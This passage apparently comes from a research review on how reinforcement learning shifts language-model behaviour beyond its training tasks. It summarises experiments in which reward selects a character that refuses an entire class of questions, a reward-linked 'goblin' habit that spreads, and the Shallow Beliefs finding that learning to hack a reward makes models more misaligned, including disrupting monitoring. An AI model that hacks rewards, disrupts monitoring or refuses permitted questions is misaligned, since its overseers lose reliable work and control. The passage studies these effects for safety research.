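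Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model that fits this description. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on multiple-choice science questions, each preceded by the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Half of the training answers came from a character, Alice, who answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B. The other half came from Bob, who did the reverse. Each answer began with the character's name, and the fine-tuned model chose each name about half the time under both labels. They were also the first, as far as either group knows, to prove that the likelier of two equally good policies keeps gaining probability relative to the other.

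The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A only and rewarded correct answers. The model became Alice every time. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. The questions were the same in both sets, so training hadn't removed the knowledge needed to answer B questions. Training on B instead selected Bob and ruined performance on A. The same pattern appeared in three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

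Here the starting probabilities are known, and they show that a small density ratio does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. Training only doubled the probability of the name Alice, which amounts to a KL divergence of about 0.7 nats on questions labelled B. Yet the model went from answering many of these questions to refusing them all. Strictly reweighting the responses to each prompt would not have changed how the model responded to these questions, because training never included them.

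In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mix of three characters, who answered questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused all later ones. The third character supplied only 5% of the data. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025, the model behaved as the second character 81% of the time, and after a further round on 2026 it behaved as the third 96% of the time. Its accuracy on questions labelled 2027 was zero throughout. Each round got the model to answer questions from the year it was trained on, but didn't make it any more willing to answer questions from the following year.

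These models are artificial, with explicit labels and characters who usually announce their names. The researchers relaxed each of these features separately, for example by having one character reason in English and the other in Chinese, but found it hard to relax them all at once. The experiment shows that selecting among existing characters can change behaviour far beyond the training tasks, but it does not show how often real base models contain motives that are so clearly separated.

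### Habits and traits that spread beyond their reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's commercial models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company later found that responses in the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses.

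A reward for sounding nerdy made the model use the words "goblin" and "gremlin" more often. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers containing either word above other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but over training the words also became more common without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's outputs went into the data for later supervised fine-tuning, which could reinforce the tendency. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

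The case supports one part of the argument for human-like goals, since a fondness for goblins is a recognisably human quirk and presumably existed in the base model. It also shows a habit spreading to prompts where, at least at first, nothing rewarded it. But OpenAI reports relative increases and shares, not how often the pretrained models used these words, so the figures don't show how rare the habit was originally or how much of the rise came from reinforcement learning alone.

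Changes in broader traits matter more for safety. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an open-source training environment in which models can learn to hack the reward, and independently replicates the finding that this makes them more misaligned on other tests. Each result averages four or five training runs. Inoculation prompting and closing the environment's loopholes each reduced the effect. Both results fit the view that a model's training implies something about its character, and that the implication depends on the context.

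The researchers then fine-tuned models, before reinforcement learning, on synthetic documents designed to override the existing association between hacking and misalignment. Tests of the models' behaviour suggested that the documents had changed their beliefs, but hacking still made them more misaligned. The documents had also raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began, mainly on a test of whether models disrupt monitoring. In a control experiment, similar documents that taught a new association instead of replacing an old one did influence what models learned from reinforcement learning. So what a model has learned before reinforcement learning can strongly affect its later character, but in this case that influence made a narrow reward more harmful.
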